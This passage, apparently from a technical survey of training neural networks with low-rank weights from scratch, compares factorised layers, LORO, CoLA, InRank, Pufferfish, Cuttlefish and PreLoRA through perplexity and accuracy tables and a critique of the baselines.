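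| Nominal size | GaLore paper: dense | GaLore paper: factorised | 2025 benchmark: dense, Adam | 2025 benchmark: dense, Stable-SPAM | 2025 benchmark: factorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 34.06 | 78.18 | 30.05 | 28.77 | 35.13 |
| 130M | 25.08 | 45.51 | 23.13 | 22.20 | 26.71 |
| 350M | 18.80 | 37.41 | 18.76 | 16.80 | 21.77 |
| 1B | 15.56 | 142.53 | 16.52 | 13.97 | 18.22 |

Stable-SPAM is a version of Adam that periodically resets the running averages of the gradient to zero and limits unusually large gradients. It gave the dense models their best perplexity at every size. The factorised models' perplexity was 20% to 30% worse than that of dense models trained with Stable-SPAM, and 10% to 17% worse than that of dense models trained with Adam.

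The failure in the GaLore paper must have come from training, not from a limit on what low-rank weights can represent, because a factorised 1B model of the same shape and rank reached 18.22 in the later study.

Glentis and colleagues, who drew both factors at random, suggested that Zhao and colleagues had started one factor at zero, as LoRA does, and that this had made the gradients vanish. The hypothesis is plausible because a factorised layer, unlike a LoRA layer, has no frozen matrix to carry the signal. If every product in a feed-forward block is zero, the block's last layer receives only zeros as input, so it gets no gradient. The earlier layers get none either, because the error signal has to pass back through the last one. The same happens in attention, so only the embeddings and the output layer can learn. Such a model predicts each token from the previous one alone. That could produce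 a perplexity of 142.53, but it fits poorly with 37.41 at 350 million parameters, which is too low for a model that sees one token.

A second study suggests that the zero start is not the whole explanation. In *Parameter and Memory Efficient Pretraining via Low-Rank Riemannian Optimization*, Mo, Huang and Pan (2025) trained a factorised 60M model from four kinds of non-zero random start, at learning rates of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001. All 12 runs were unstable, with sudden jumps in the loss, and the final perplexity was poor. Glentis and colleagues tested those learning rates and also 0.002 and 0.003, so the workable range may be narrow. The instability may also come from growth in the factors' spectral norms, the problem that Spectron addresses. No experiment has settled which of these differences accounts for the gap.

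Glentis and colleagues then improved plain factorisation with two changes, both applied every 200 steps. They recomputed the SVD of the product of each pair of factors and divided its singular values evenly between the two, as in spectral initialisation. This changes the factors but not their product, so the model's output stays the same. They proved that an even division gives the best bound on how much the curvature of the loss varies between directions near a good solution. Gradient descent is slower when the curvature varies more. They also reset Adam's running averages to zero and restarted the learning rate with a short warm-up.

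With both changes, the 1B model's perplexity fell from 18.22 to 15.01. Across the four model sizes, the gap to dense training with Stable-SPAM narrowed to between 7% and 17%. The factorised 1B model also beat dense training with plain Adam, which reached 16.52, but that baseline lacked the resets and its settings came from a limited search.

Glentis and colleagues concluded from their benchmark that restoring full rank is the key to better results. Adding a sparse matrix to the factors, as SLTrain does, lowered perplexity at 1B from 18.22 to 15.40, which supports their conclusion. But rebalancing and resetting lowered perplexity to 15.01 without adding any rank. At that size, at least, much of the extra perplexity from plain factorisation came from how the factors were trained.

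They also plotted perplexity against computation, which they estimated as six times the number of non-embedding parameters times the number of training tokens. Dense and factorised models improved at similar rates as computation grew, and the amount of computation predicted quality better than the type of layer did. Some of the gap in the table therefore comes from the factorised model using less computation. The gap would be smaller if the factorised model trained on enough extra text to match the dense model's computation.

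### LORO: treating the two factors as one matrix

Mo and colleagues traced the problem to how the factors are updated. In the update AAᵀG + GBBᵀ, the first term keeps the part of the gradient G that the columns of A can express, and the second keeps the part that the columns of B can express. Any part that both terms keep is counted twice, and large factors magnify the whole update.

A small example shows both effects. Suppose the gradient G is a 2 × 2 matrix of ones, and the factors A and B are each the column (1, 0). The update has rows (2, 1) and (1, 0), with the top-left entry counted twice. If A is (3, 0) instead, the same gradient gives rows (10, 9) and (1, 0). In both cases, the steepest direction that keeps the matrix at rank one to first order has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0).

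Their optimiser, LORO (low-rank Riemannian optimiser), moves the product in that direction. Riemannian optimisation is the general technique of taking steepest-descent steps on a curved surface, which here is the set of all matrices of rank r. An exact LORO step works as follows:

1. It computes the direction P_A G + G P_B − P_A G P_B, where P_A = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ and P_B = B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ. The inverses remove the effect of the factors' size, and the last term removes the double counting. The formula needs only the gradients GB and GᵀA, which the backward pass already supplies, so G itself never has to exist.
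2. It moves the product a short way against this direction. The result can have rank up to 2r.
3. It returns to rank r by keeping the r largest singular values. The SVD for this involves only a 2r × 2r matrix.
4. It divides each remaining singular value evenly between the two factors.

Exact steps are slow, so LORO takes one every 500 steps, or every 200 for the 1B model. At each one, it clears Adam's running averages and warms up the learning rate over five steps. In between, it updates the factors with Adam as in plain factorisation, but multiplies the learning rate by r divided by the width, a ratio that is usually a quarter. A 60M run of 10,000 steps therefore contains about 20 exact steps.

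Those few steps are necessary. In a 130M model, training broke down when the exact steps were 750 or more steps apart, and it failed or did poorly without the reduced learning rate between them. Mo and colleagues also tried replacing the exact step with a simple SVD rebalancing of the factors, which gave worse results, especially when done more often. This seems at odds with the gains that Glentis and colleagues got from rebalancing and resetting every 200 steps. The two groups used different learning rates and starting values, and neither tested the other's method.

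LORO's perplexities were 33.96, 24.59, 18.84 and 15.19 at the four sizes, against 34.06, 24.36, 18.80 and 15.56 for dense models. Its 1B model had 609 million parameters, compared with 1,339 million for the dense one. But Mo and colleagues took the dense figures from earlier papers, including the GaLore paper. LORO's 15.19 is about 9% worse than the Stable-SPAM result of 13.97 for a model of the same shape trained on the same amount of text. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) repeats the finding that LORO matches dense training at 1B, but this holds only against the weaker baseline that Mo and colleagues used.

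A fairer test of the low-rank layer itself compares it with a dense model that has equally few parameters. Mo and colleagues built such models by cutting either the width or the number of layers:

| Model | Perplexity at 94M parameters | Perplexity at 185M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, fewer layers | 28.49 | 21.67 |
| Dense, narrower | 25.34 | 21.40 |
| Factorised, LORO | 24.59 | 18.84 |

The factorised model outperformed the narrower dense model at both sizes, by 12% at 185 million parameters. For a fixed memory budget, keeping the layers wide and limiting their rank therefore seems better than shrinking the whole network. Perplexity still depended heavily on rank. In the 60M model, whose width is 512, it rose from 31.54 at rank 256 to 33.96 at 128, 39.40 at 64 and 49.88 at 32.

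### CoLA: a nonlinearity between the factors

CoLA, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in 2025, changes the layer instead of the optimiser. A factorised layer computes ABᵀx for an input x, and in a feed-forward block a nonlinear function σ then acts on the result. CoLA moves that function to the middle:

h = Aσ(Bᵀx).

The nonlinearity now acts on the r numbers between the factors instead of on the full-width output. A single matrix can therefore no longer replace the two factors, so the layer is a small two-layer network with a narrow hidden layer rather than a low-rank linear map.

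If σ sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, each input turns off some of the r channels, and the layer acts as a different low-rank matrix for each pattern of active channels. The layer can therefore compute functions that no single matrix can. As with a single low-rank matrix, though, its output depends on the input only through the r numbers in Bᵀx and always lies in the span of A's r columns.

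The change also rules out rebalancing the factors by SVD, which works only when their product is all that matters, and LORO's exact step, which needs a single low-rank matrix to update. Developers cannot multiply the factors into one dense matrix after training. *ELAS* (2026), a later method for training low-rank models, builds on LORO rather than CoLA because a plain product keeps the finished model simpler to run.

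Training has to store each layer's intermediate results for the backward pass, and a plain factorised layer adds r more numbers per token. Of the weight-factorising methods that Glentis and colleagues surveyed, only CoLA also reduces the memory for these results. They did not benchmark it, but it came close to dense quality in the 2026 comparison by Shivagunde and colleagues.

DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model from 2024, trains low-rank projections from scratch in its attention layers. Its multi-head latent attention computes keys and values through a much narrower shared vector from the first step. This is only a partial case of low-rank training, because the feed-forward matrices stay dense and the design's main purpose is to save memory during inference.

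## InRank: starting at rank two and adding rank

The methods in the previous section fix each layer's rank before training, whereas InRank, by Zhao and colleagues, finds the rank during training. It starts at rank two and adds more whenever a measurement of the factors suggests that their rank is too low. InRank is based on a theory that a network learns its strongest directions first and its weaker ones later. If the theory is right, a network needs little rank at the start and more later, the reverse of the initial high-rank phase that Lialin and colleagues suggested.

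### Greedy low-rank learning

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, studied a simple case, in which training fits a single matrix W. They wrote W as UUᵀ, with U square so that W could have any rank, and trained U by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In one of their examples, the target is a matrix with singular values μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and W starts with the same tiny strength α in every direction. Each strength σ then follows

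dσ/dt = 2σ(μ − σ).

While σ is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2μ, so it reaches its target after a time of about ln(1/α) / (2μ). A direction with twice the target strength takes half the time. As α shrinks towards zero, the gaps between these times grow, and the directions appear one at a time, from strongest to weakest.

Under some further assumptions, gradient flow from a near-zero start follows the same path as an algorithm that Li, Luo and Lyu called greedy low-rank learning:

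1. Train a matrix of rank one until the loss stops falling.
2. Check whether a higher rank could lower the loss further, and stop if it could not.
3. Otherwise, add one column of tiny numbers to U, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.
4. Train again and return to step 2.

Deep linear networks, which multiply several matrices with no nonlinear function between them, may behave the same way. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021), Jacot, Ged and colleagues conjectured that these networks follow the greedy path, but Zhao and colleagues point out that the proof covers only the first, rank-one step.

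The theory is hard to use because it needs starting weights close to zero. Weights of exactly zero receive no gradient, and tiny ones take a long time to grow. Practical networks start from full-rank random matrices of ordinary size, so Zhao and colleagues applied the theory to the cumulative weight update, which always starts at zero.

### The theorem for ordinary starting weights

Zhao and colleagues proved their result for a linear network with two weight matrices, y = W₂W₁x. The training data determine a matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs, and the singular values of that matrix are the strengths that the product W₂W₁ should learn. Take one direction with target strength s, in which the product starts with strength u₀. In that direction, the cumulative update of the product at time t is

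u(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀) − u₀,

where τ is a constant that sets the time scale.

The formula comes from the same equation as in the single-matrix case. Let the two matrices have strengths a and b in this direction. They change at the rates b(s − ab) and a(s − ab). If a and b are equal, their product u = ab changes at the rate 2u(s − u), which gives an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow while u is small, fastest halfway to the target, and slow again near the end. The product reaches half of its target strength at

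t = (τ / 2s) · ln((s − u₀) / u₀).

The table gives this time for a strong and a weak direction at three starting strengths:

| Starting strength u₀ | Strong direction, s = 10 | Weak direction, s = 1 | Weak time / strong time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.81τ | 6.91τ | 8.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.35τ | 2.30τ | 6.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.17τ | 0.42τ | 2.4 |

With u₀ = 0.01, the strong direction reaches half its target at 0.35τ. By then the weak one has grown only from 0.01 to about 0.02, so the cumulative update is close to rank one. With u₀ = 0.3, the network learns the two directions much closer together in time. So although the theorem allows starting weights of any size, directions appear one by one only if the starting strengths are small compared with the targets and the targets differ clearly.

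The proof also depends on several assumptions:

- The network is linear, the loss is the squared error, and training takes infinitely small steps.
- The training inputs are all perpendicular to one another, which is impossible when there are more examples than numbers in each input.
- In each direction, the two matrices start with equal strength.
- The starting matrices already line up with the singular directions of the correlation matrix.

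The last assumption is the strongest, because the product of the two matrices has to point in the right directions from the start, and the random matrices of a real network do not. Zhao and colleagues describe the theorem as holding for arbitrary orthogonal starting weights, but the arbitrary part is a rotation between the two matrices that cancels in their product. The theorem also applies to the product of the layers, while InRank works on each layer separately.

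To test this prediction, Zhao and colleagues trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, from several ordinary kinds of starting weights. A few singular values of its cumulative updates grew early, as predicted. The same pattern was clear in the feed-forward layers of a transformer, but all the singular values rose above zero in its attention layers and in two kinds of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs.

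Adding layers to the recurrent networks brought the low-rank pattern back, but these deeper networks did worse on new data. When Zhao and colleagues lowered the learning rate or enlarged the batch to fix this in the deeper GRU, the pattern faded again. At least in that case, the low-rank updates came with poor training settings, so they are not a reliable sign that a network is learning well.

### How the algorithm adds rank

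InRank writes a layer's matrix as

W = W₀ + UV,

where W₀ is the random starting matrix, which stays frozen, and UV is an adapter that represents the cumulative update. U has one column, and V one row, for each direction that the adapter can use. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws W₀ by an ordinary rule.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to W₀ and finds the gradient's strongest singular directions. U and V start as tiny multiples of these directions, and the rank r starts at 2.
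3. It trains U and V with an ordinary optimiser.
4. At every step, or every few steps, it computes the singular values of UV and from them the explained ratio g.
5. If g is below a threshold of 0.9, it raises r until g reaches the threshold. U and V get new columns and rows filled with small random numbers.

The factors always hold more directions than the current rank, r. Zhao and colleagues call the extra directions a buffer and set its size, b, to 100. InRank needs the buffer to judge whether r is enough, because a product of exactly r directions has no further singular values to check. A model that starts at rank two trains 102 directions in each layer from the first step. Zhao and colleagues found that neither the starting rank nor the buffer size made much difference to the results.

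With s₁, s₂ and so on for the singular values of UV in descending order, the explained ratio is

g = 1 − var(s₍r+1₎, …, s₍r+b₎) / var(s₁, …, s₍r+b₎).

A ratio near 1 is meant to indicate that the buffer contains little of importance. But the variance measures how much the buffer's singular values differ from one another, so it does not detect a buffer whose values are all large and equal. *Understanding and Improving Efficiency in Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, 2025), the doctoral thesis of InRank's first author, instead defines the ratio as the sum of the first r singular values divided by the sum of all r + b.

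A matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 shows the difference. Suppose the rank and the buffer are both 2. The two buffer values are equal, so their variance is zero and the first formula gives g = 1, which means no more rank is needed. The second formula gives 6/8 = 0.75, which is below the threshold, so InRank would add rank. Even so, the ranks reported in the paper and the thesis never differ by more than one across three thresholds and two model sizes. Both sets of runs probably used the same formula, but it is unclear which.

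The rank rose mostly near the start of training. Zhao and colleagues plotted it over the first 5% of the run for several layers of each model, and it grew quickly and then changed little. This is consistent with the cumulative update gaining its main directions early. It does not show whether later updates need less rank. UV holds the sum of all updates so far, and the rule never removes a direction, so the rank cannot fall.

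### InRank-Efficient

The basic form of InRank makes the model larger. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, grows from 124 million parameters to 147.7 million because InRank keeps the frozen matrices and adds the factors. The repeated SVDs also take time.

Zhao and colleagues therefore developed InRank-Efficient, which searches for the rank only during the first epoch, or pass through the training text. At the end of that epoch, it adds UV to W₀, computes the SVD of the sum, and keeps only as many singular values as the rank it has found. It then trains the resulting pair of factors at that fixed rank, with no frozen matrix, for the remaining 99 epochs of their 100-epoch runs. The learning-rate warm-up also lasted one epoch, so the search ended before any training at the full learning rate.

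The search itself needs W₀. When Zhao and colleagues left it out, the gradients vanished and training failed, because U and V start with tiny values. This supports Glentis and colleagues' suggestion that starting from zero caused the failure in the GaLore paper.

A feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 small measures 768 × 3,072, and the search gave an average rank of 254. In a random matrix of this shape, the 254 largest singular values account for only about 53% of the sum of squared singular values. Unless the first epoch changed the matrix greatly, the cut at the end of that epoch discards nearly half of this sum. The remaining factors then resemble those of spectral initialisation, so InRank-Efficient is close to plain factorisation at a rank chosen by a short search.

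InRank never trains dense weights in the feed-forward layers, so it has no dense warm-up there. However, Zhao and colleagues applied it only to those layers and kept the attention matrices and embeddings dense throughout. Feed-forward matrices make up about 46% of the parameters in GPT-2 small, so most of that model stayed dense. They make up 57% of the medium model and 61% of the large one.

### Results on GPT-2

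Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of GPT-2 from scratch on WikiText-103, which contains about 100 million words. The dense and low-rank models used the same optimiser (AdamW), learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs. As a control, they also trained models whose rank was fixed from the start at the value that InRank-Efficient had found:

| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large |
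|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, dense | 19.3 | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| Perplexity, InRank-Efficient | 19.6 | 20.2 | 20.4 |
| Perplexity, rank fixed from the start | 19.7 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Average rank found / full rank | 254 / 768 | 286 / 1,024 | 312 / 1,280 |
| Parameters, dense / InRank-Efficient | 124M / 91M | 354M / 223M | 774M / 445M |
| Training hours, dense / InRank-Efficient | 23.9 / 19.1 | 28.7 / 18.0 | 55.6 / 34.6 |
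| Training memory in GB, dense / InRank-Efficient | 27 / 24.7 | 73 / 65.1 | 71 / 58.2 |

InRank-Efficient did slightly worse than the dense model at the smallest size and slightly better at the other two. It cut training time by 20%, 37% and 38%, and memory by 9%, 11% and 18%. The number of parameters fell much more than memory did, by 26% to 43%.

An earlier workshop version of the paper, *Incremental Low-Rank Learning* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), reported different savings for the medium model, with training time cut by 20% and memory by 37%. In the thesis, which contains the figures behind these percentages, the memory listed for the small and medium models equals two bytes per parameter, so the 37% is a reduction in the size of the stored weights. Memory in use during training, measured later, fell by 11%.

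The control tests whether growing the rank during training matters. InRank-Efficient beat the fixed-rank model by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that growing the rank acts as regularisation, meaning that it helps the model do well on new text. In the thesis, when Zhao repeated runs three times, test perplexity varied by 0.05 to 0.14. The gap of 0.1 for the small model may therefore be chance, but the other two are probably real if the noise in these runs was similar.

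The fixed-rank models came within 0.4 of the dense models at the small size and within 0.1 at the other two, without growing in rank or using a dense warm-up. Someone who already knew the right rank would have gained little from the search.

### The choice of threshold

The threshold decides how much rank InRank-Efficient adds. Zhao and colleagues tried three values:

| Threshold | GPT-2 small: perplexity (rank, hours) | GPT-2 medium: perplexity (rank, hours) | GPT-2 large: perplexity (rank, hours) |
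|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20.2 (152, 18.3) | 21.0 (168, 16.8) | 21.3 (179, 32.7) |
| 0.85 | 19.9 (192, 18.8) | 20.4 (213, 17.4) | 20.8 (230, 33.7) |
| 0.90 | 19.6 (254, 19.1) | 20.2 (286, 18.0) | 20.4 (312, 34.6) |

Perplexity improved with every increase in the threshold, including the last one, to 0.9. In the large model, moving from 0.8 to 0.9 raised the rank by 74% but the training time by only 6%. A threshold above 0.9 might have given better models in almost the same training time.

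The sweep also casts some doubt on the claim that InRank finds the intrinsic rank, the smallest that matches dense training. Zhao and colleagues supported the claim by training GPT-2 small at fixed ranks from 25 to 400, and the rank InRank found agreed with the intrinsic rank they read off the resulting curve. But the small model did not reach the dense perplexity of 19.3 at any of the three thresholds. The rank InRank finds depends on the threshold, which a developer has to choose by comparing finished models. However, the same threshold worked reasonably well at all three model sizes, so a developer could tune it on a small model and reuse it on a larger one.

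### Overfitting as an explanation

The dense models in these experiments did worse as they grew, with perplexity rising from 19.3 (small) to 20.6 (medium) to 20.9 (large) while the number of parameters rose sixfold. The learning rate may explain part of the increase from small to medium, since the small model's was four times as high as the others'. But the medium and large models shared the same settings, and the large one was still worse. In the thesis, where all sizes used the same starting learning rate, the medium dense model was again worse than the small one, at 19.5 against 18.5.

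Overfitting would explain this. The models saw the same 100 million words 100 times, and the large one has about seven parameters per word, so it can memorise text instead of learning patterns that carry over. A low-rank model has fewer weights to train, so it can memorise less. Consistent with this, InRank-Efficient does worse than the dense model at the smallest size and beats it by a growing margin at the larger ones. Its perplexity also worsens with size, from 19.6 to 20.4, as it would if low rank reduced overfitting without removing it.

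Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, reproduced the pattern under controlled conditions. They trained dense models on 200 million tokens of web text, repeated many times, with a weight decay of 0.1, the same value that Zhao and colleagues used. A model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for each size. When they also tuned the weight decay, the best values were between 0.8 and 3.2, and the larger models were consistently better. Their best runs repeated the text only 8 to 16 times, compared with 100 in the InRank experiments.

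The dense GPT-2 models were therefore probably weak baselines. With stronger weight decay and fewer epochs, the medium and large ones might have beaten InRank-Efficient, although better settings could have helped the low-rank models too. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) shows that batch size also matters. When training repeats the same text, smaller batches can reach a lower loss on new text, even when every run has the same time limit. Zhao and colleagues used one batch size for every model.

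Results from repeated text also carry over poorly to ordinary pre-training, in which a model sees most text once. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), strong weight decay cut the coefficient that measures overfitting by about 70%, but it raised the loss at every compute budget when models saw the text only once. If low rank similarly helped GPT-2 by reducing overfitting, it would help only where models overfit. On web text without repetition, Glentis and colleagues found that plain factorisation did worse than dense training at every size.

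The thesis shows how easily the comparison can change, even on the same repeated text. Its runs used Adam with a starting learning rate of 0.001, and the dense models won at both sizes:

| Validation perplexity in the thesis | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 18.5 | 19.5 |
| InRank | 18.6 | 19.6 |
| InRank-Efficient | 18.9 | 19.9 |

The basic form of InRank, which keeps the frozen matrix, came within 0.1 of the dense model, and InRank-Efficient fell 0.4 behind. Zhao attributes this gap to the removal of W₀. On separate test text, however, InRank-Efficient did better than InRank. The medium model scored 21.23 with InRank-Efficient and 22.14 with InRank, averaged over three runs, so neither version is clearly better. The thesis has no test result for a dense model.

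### Numerical precision

Zhao and colleagues also found that InRank-Efficient made training more stable. The dense medium and large models often failed to converge when trained with 16-bit numbers, so the main comparison used 32 bits for both methods at these sizes. InRank-Efficient trained successfully in 16 bits, with almost the same perplexity (20.3 instead of 20.2 for the medium model, and 20.5 instead of 20.4 for the large one). Using 16 bits cut its training time to 13.2 and 25.1 hours, less than half the time the dense models took in 32 bits.

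It is unclear how much of this is due to low rank. Dense models of this size normally train well with 16-bit arithmetic, so the failures may have come from the settings of these runs. A better-tuned dense model that trained in 16 bits would also take much less time than the 28.7 and 55.6 hours in the table, which would reduce InRank's speed advantage.

### Later work

Language-model studies since InRank have mostly moved to harder tests. *LaX* (2025), for example, replaced every linear layer of LLaMA-style models with a low-rank layer and trained on C4 without repeating any text. *LOST* (2025) describes earlier attempts to train in low rank from scratch as limited to small models or to feed-forward layers, and the second limit applies to InRank. The 2026 comparison by Shivagunde and colleagues does not include InRank, so it is still unclear how InRank would perform with factorised attention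 layers on text that the model sees once.

*Dynamic Rank Adjustment for Accurate and Efficient Neural Network Training* (2025) proposes a method that also changes the rank during training, but lowers it as well as raising it. The network trains in low rank, except in selected epochs when its matrices are raised to full rank before being cut down again. The full-rank epochs are meant to restore the effective rank that weights lose during low-rank training. They also come in the middle of the run, on the premise that a network may need dense training more than once, whereas InRank avoids dense training in the feed-forward layers altogether.

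## Cuttlefish and PreLoRA: switching when a measurement settles

Unlike InRank, Cuttlefish and PreLoRA train dense weights first. They compute a number from those weights at regular intervals and switch to low rank when the number stops changing. Cuttlefish builds on an earlier method, Pufferfish, in which researchers chose when to switch themselves.

### Pufferfish: a switch chosen by hand

Wang, Agarwal and Papailiopoulos (2021), in *Pufferfish*, set out to speed up training that runs on several machines at once. The machines have to exchange gradients after every step, and a factorised layer has fewer gradients to send. The procedure is short:

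1. Train the dense network for a chosen number of epochs.
2. Split each matrix into two factors by the truncated SVD of spectral initialisation, at a quarter of full rank.
3. Discard the dense matrices and train the factors for the rest of the run.

The first few layers stay dense throughout, because approximation errors there carry through to every later layer. So does the final classifier.

For ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs, the switch came at epoch 10 of 90. It came at epoch 80 of 300 on CIFAR-10, 10 of 40 for an LSTM language model, and 10 of 400 for a translation transformer. The dense warm-ups took from 2.5% to 27% of the run and followed no common rule. The paper lists the need to tune the switch epoch and the number of dense layers as a limitation.

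Three image networks show how much each precaution contributed to accuracy:

| Network and dataset | Nearly all layers factorised from the start | Early layers dense, no dense warm-up | Early layers dense, with a dense warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.75% | 93.92% | 94.87% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 93.34% | 93.53% | 93.89% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.03% | 75.85% | 76.43% |

The dense warm-up added 0.4 to 1 percentage point. On ImageNet, keeping most layers dense appears to matter far more than the warm-up, but the 71.03% run also lacked two training refinements that the other runs had. In the LSTM, the dense warm-up lowered test perplexity from 92.04 to 88.72, close to the dense model's 88.16.

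The transformer result is harder to interpret. Factorising cut the model from 49.0 to 26.7 million weights, yet its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 19.05 to 26.87. A poorly tuned dense baseline is a more likely explanation than the regularisation effect the paper suggests, because the smaller model also had lower perplexity on its training text (10.27 against 13.68), and regularisation normally raises training perplexity. The paper reports no transformer run without the ten-epoch dense warm-up, so it is unclear whether the warm-up mattered.

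### How Cuttlefish decides

Cuttlefish, by a team with the same lead author, automatically chooses which layers to factorise, when to switch and what rank to use. Even a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained for 100 epochs, has about two million combinations of these settings, so trying them all would take far more compute than low-rank training saves.

Before training, Cuttlefish chooses which layers to factorise by testing one group at a time. It factorises the group at a quarter of full rank, times ten training steps, and compares them with ten steps of the dense version. It selects the group only if the dense steps take more than 1.5 times as long. This profiling took about four seconds for ResNet-18.

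Early convolutional layers usually fail the test. They apply a few small filters to large images, so the processor spends much of its time moving data, and doing less arithmetic saves little time. A transformer's blocks all have the same shape, so Cuttlefish doesn't choose between them and factorises every block, leaving only the embeddings dense. In DeiT-small, an image transformer, reducing the layers to a quarter of full rank made the feed-forward layers 1.73 times as fast on average, but the attention layers only 1.26 times as fast.

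**When to switch.** At the end of each epoch, Cuttlefish computes the stable rank of every layer it plans to factorise. Wang and colleagues observed that these values change quickly at first and then level off, so Cuttlefish switches to low-rank training once the rate of change in every layer is at most ε = 0.1 per epoch. The printed condition has no absolute value, so taken literally it would also accept a rapidly falling stable rank, but it presumably refers to the size of the change.

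The threshold is absolute, so the test is stricter for layers with a high stable rank. A stable rank of 10 has to stay steady to within 1%, and a stable rank of 200 to within 0.05%. Computing the singular values for ResNet-18 took about half a second per epoch.

**What rank.** Stable rank is usually too low to serve directly as the rank of a factorised layer. Cuttlefish corrects it by assuming that a random starting matrix should count as full rank:

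working rank = stable rank at the switch × (full rank / stable rank at the start).

A layer with a full rank of 512 and an initial stable rank of 200 has a correction factor of 2.56. If its stable rank settles at 50, its working rank is 128.

The corrected stable rank is still sensitive to a single large singular value. For the earlier 1,024 × 1,024 random matrix with its largest singular value doubled, the correction factor is 4 and the working rank would be about 260. Cutting the matrix to that rank would discard more than a third of the sum of its squared singular values, even though training had changed only one direction.

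Cuttlefish then splits each matrix into low-rank factors by SVD, as Pufferfish does, but with a separate rank for each layer, and discards the dense matrix. Later training can change the directions the factors span, but cannot increase their number.

### What Cuttlefish achieved

Wang and colleagues trained four convolutional networks, one image transformer (DeiT-base) and ResMLP, which replaces attention with feed-forward layers. In each pair of figures below, the dense network comes first:

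| Network and dataset | Average switch epoch / total | Parameters, millions | Accuracy, % | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.3 / 300 | 11.2 / 2.0 | 94.41 / 94.73 | 0.82 / 0.70 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 97.3 / 300 | 20.0 / 1.9 | 93.41 / 93.54 | 0.50 / 0.42 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 19.3 / 90 | 25.6 / 14.7 | 77.0 / 76.44 | 67.0 / 56.7 |
| WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 21.3 / 90 | 68.9 / 37.4 | 78.1 / 78.0 | 147.8 / 112.7 |
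| DeiT-base, ImageNet | 59.5 / 300 | 86.6 / 58.3 | 81.8 / 81.52 | not reported |
| ResMLP-S36, ImageNet | 40.5 / 300 | 44.7 / 29.4 | 80.1 / 78.94 | not reported |

The convolutional networks kept nearly all their accuracy, but the time savings were modest. ResNet-18 lost more than four fifths of its weights but finished only 15% sooner, partly because it spent 27% of its epochs in dense training. Even after the switch to low rank, epochs ran only about 1.25 times as fast.

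Cuttlefish's automatic switch brought little improvement over a hand-picked one. Pufferfish switched ResNet-50 at epoch 10 and reached 76.36% accuracy with 15.2 million parameters, while Cuttlefish reached 76.44% with 14.7 million. The main advantage of switching automatically is that researchers don't need trial runs to choose the epoch. The timing does affect the result. When Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and switched at epoch 0, 40, 80 or 120, neither the earliest nor the latest switch gave the best accuracy.

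For DeiT-base, the stable-rank test determined the switch epoch, but the working rank caused a significant loss of accuracy, so Wang and colleagues set the rank to half of the maximum by hand. They found that keeping 80% of the sum of the singular values in DeiT's matrices took about half of the full rank or more. They also left the square matrix at the end of each attention block dense, because at half rank its two 768 × 384 factors would have as many weights as the full 768 × 768 matrix. They set ResMLP's rank to half of the maximum by hand as well.

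With uncorrected stable rank, DeiT-base shrank to 12.5 million parameters and its accuracy fell to 64.80%. Wang and colleagues proposed using the larger of the working rank and the rank that keeps 80% of the sum of the singular values, but left this idea for future work.

The Cuttlefish paper also compared its DeiT-base with a Pufferfish version of exactly the same size, which factorised only the second half of the blocks, at a quarter of full rank. The Pufferfish version reached 81.15% accuracy, against 81.52% for Cuttlefish. This suggests that a mild rank reduction across the whole transformer does less harm than a severe one in half of it, though the two models also switched to low rank at different epochs.

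Cuttlefish's evidence on language models is limited. In pre-training BERT-large on Wikipedia and books, it reduced the model from 345 to 249 million parameters, and the loss on masked words rose from 1.58 to 1.60. The paper gives neither the switch point nor the training time. It also fine-tuned a factorised BERT-base on GLUE, a set of language tests. The factorised model had 48.8 million parameters and averaged 82.0, against 82.5 for the full model with 108.3 million. This experiment started from a model that had finished dense pre-training and was set to switch after one epoch, so it did not test the stable-rank signal.

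The paper has no experiments on models that predict the next token, such as GPT. In such models, the early levelling-off of stable rank that Dolatabadi and colleagues measured under AdamW could trigger a very early switch. Large language models also train on most of their text only once, so a researcher would have to measure at an interval other than the epoch.

### How PreLoRA decides

*PreLoRA* keeps the dense matrix and adds an adapter to it. Its developers trained ViT-Large, an image transformer with about 300 million parameters, normally on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet dataset (ImageNet-1k). They found that the weight norms changed a great deal at first and had almost settled by epoch 150. They concluded that later updates are small refinements, which an adapter should be able to express.

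The test for switching uses three consecutive windows of three epochs. For each of five kinds of matrix, including the three that produce the attention inputs, PreLoRA averages the norm over all the layers. It then computes the percentage change in that norm, and in the training loss, from each window to the next. The test passes if every change in norm is at most τ and every change in loss is at most ζ. The developers tried three pairs of thresholds:

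| Setting | τ, norm | ζ, loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| Middle | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Strictest | 0.25% | 1.0% |

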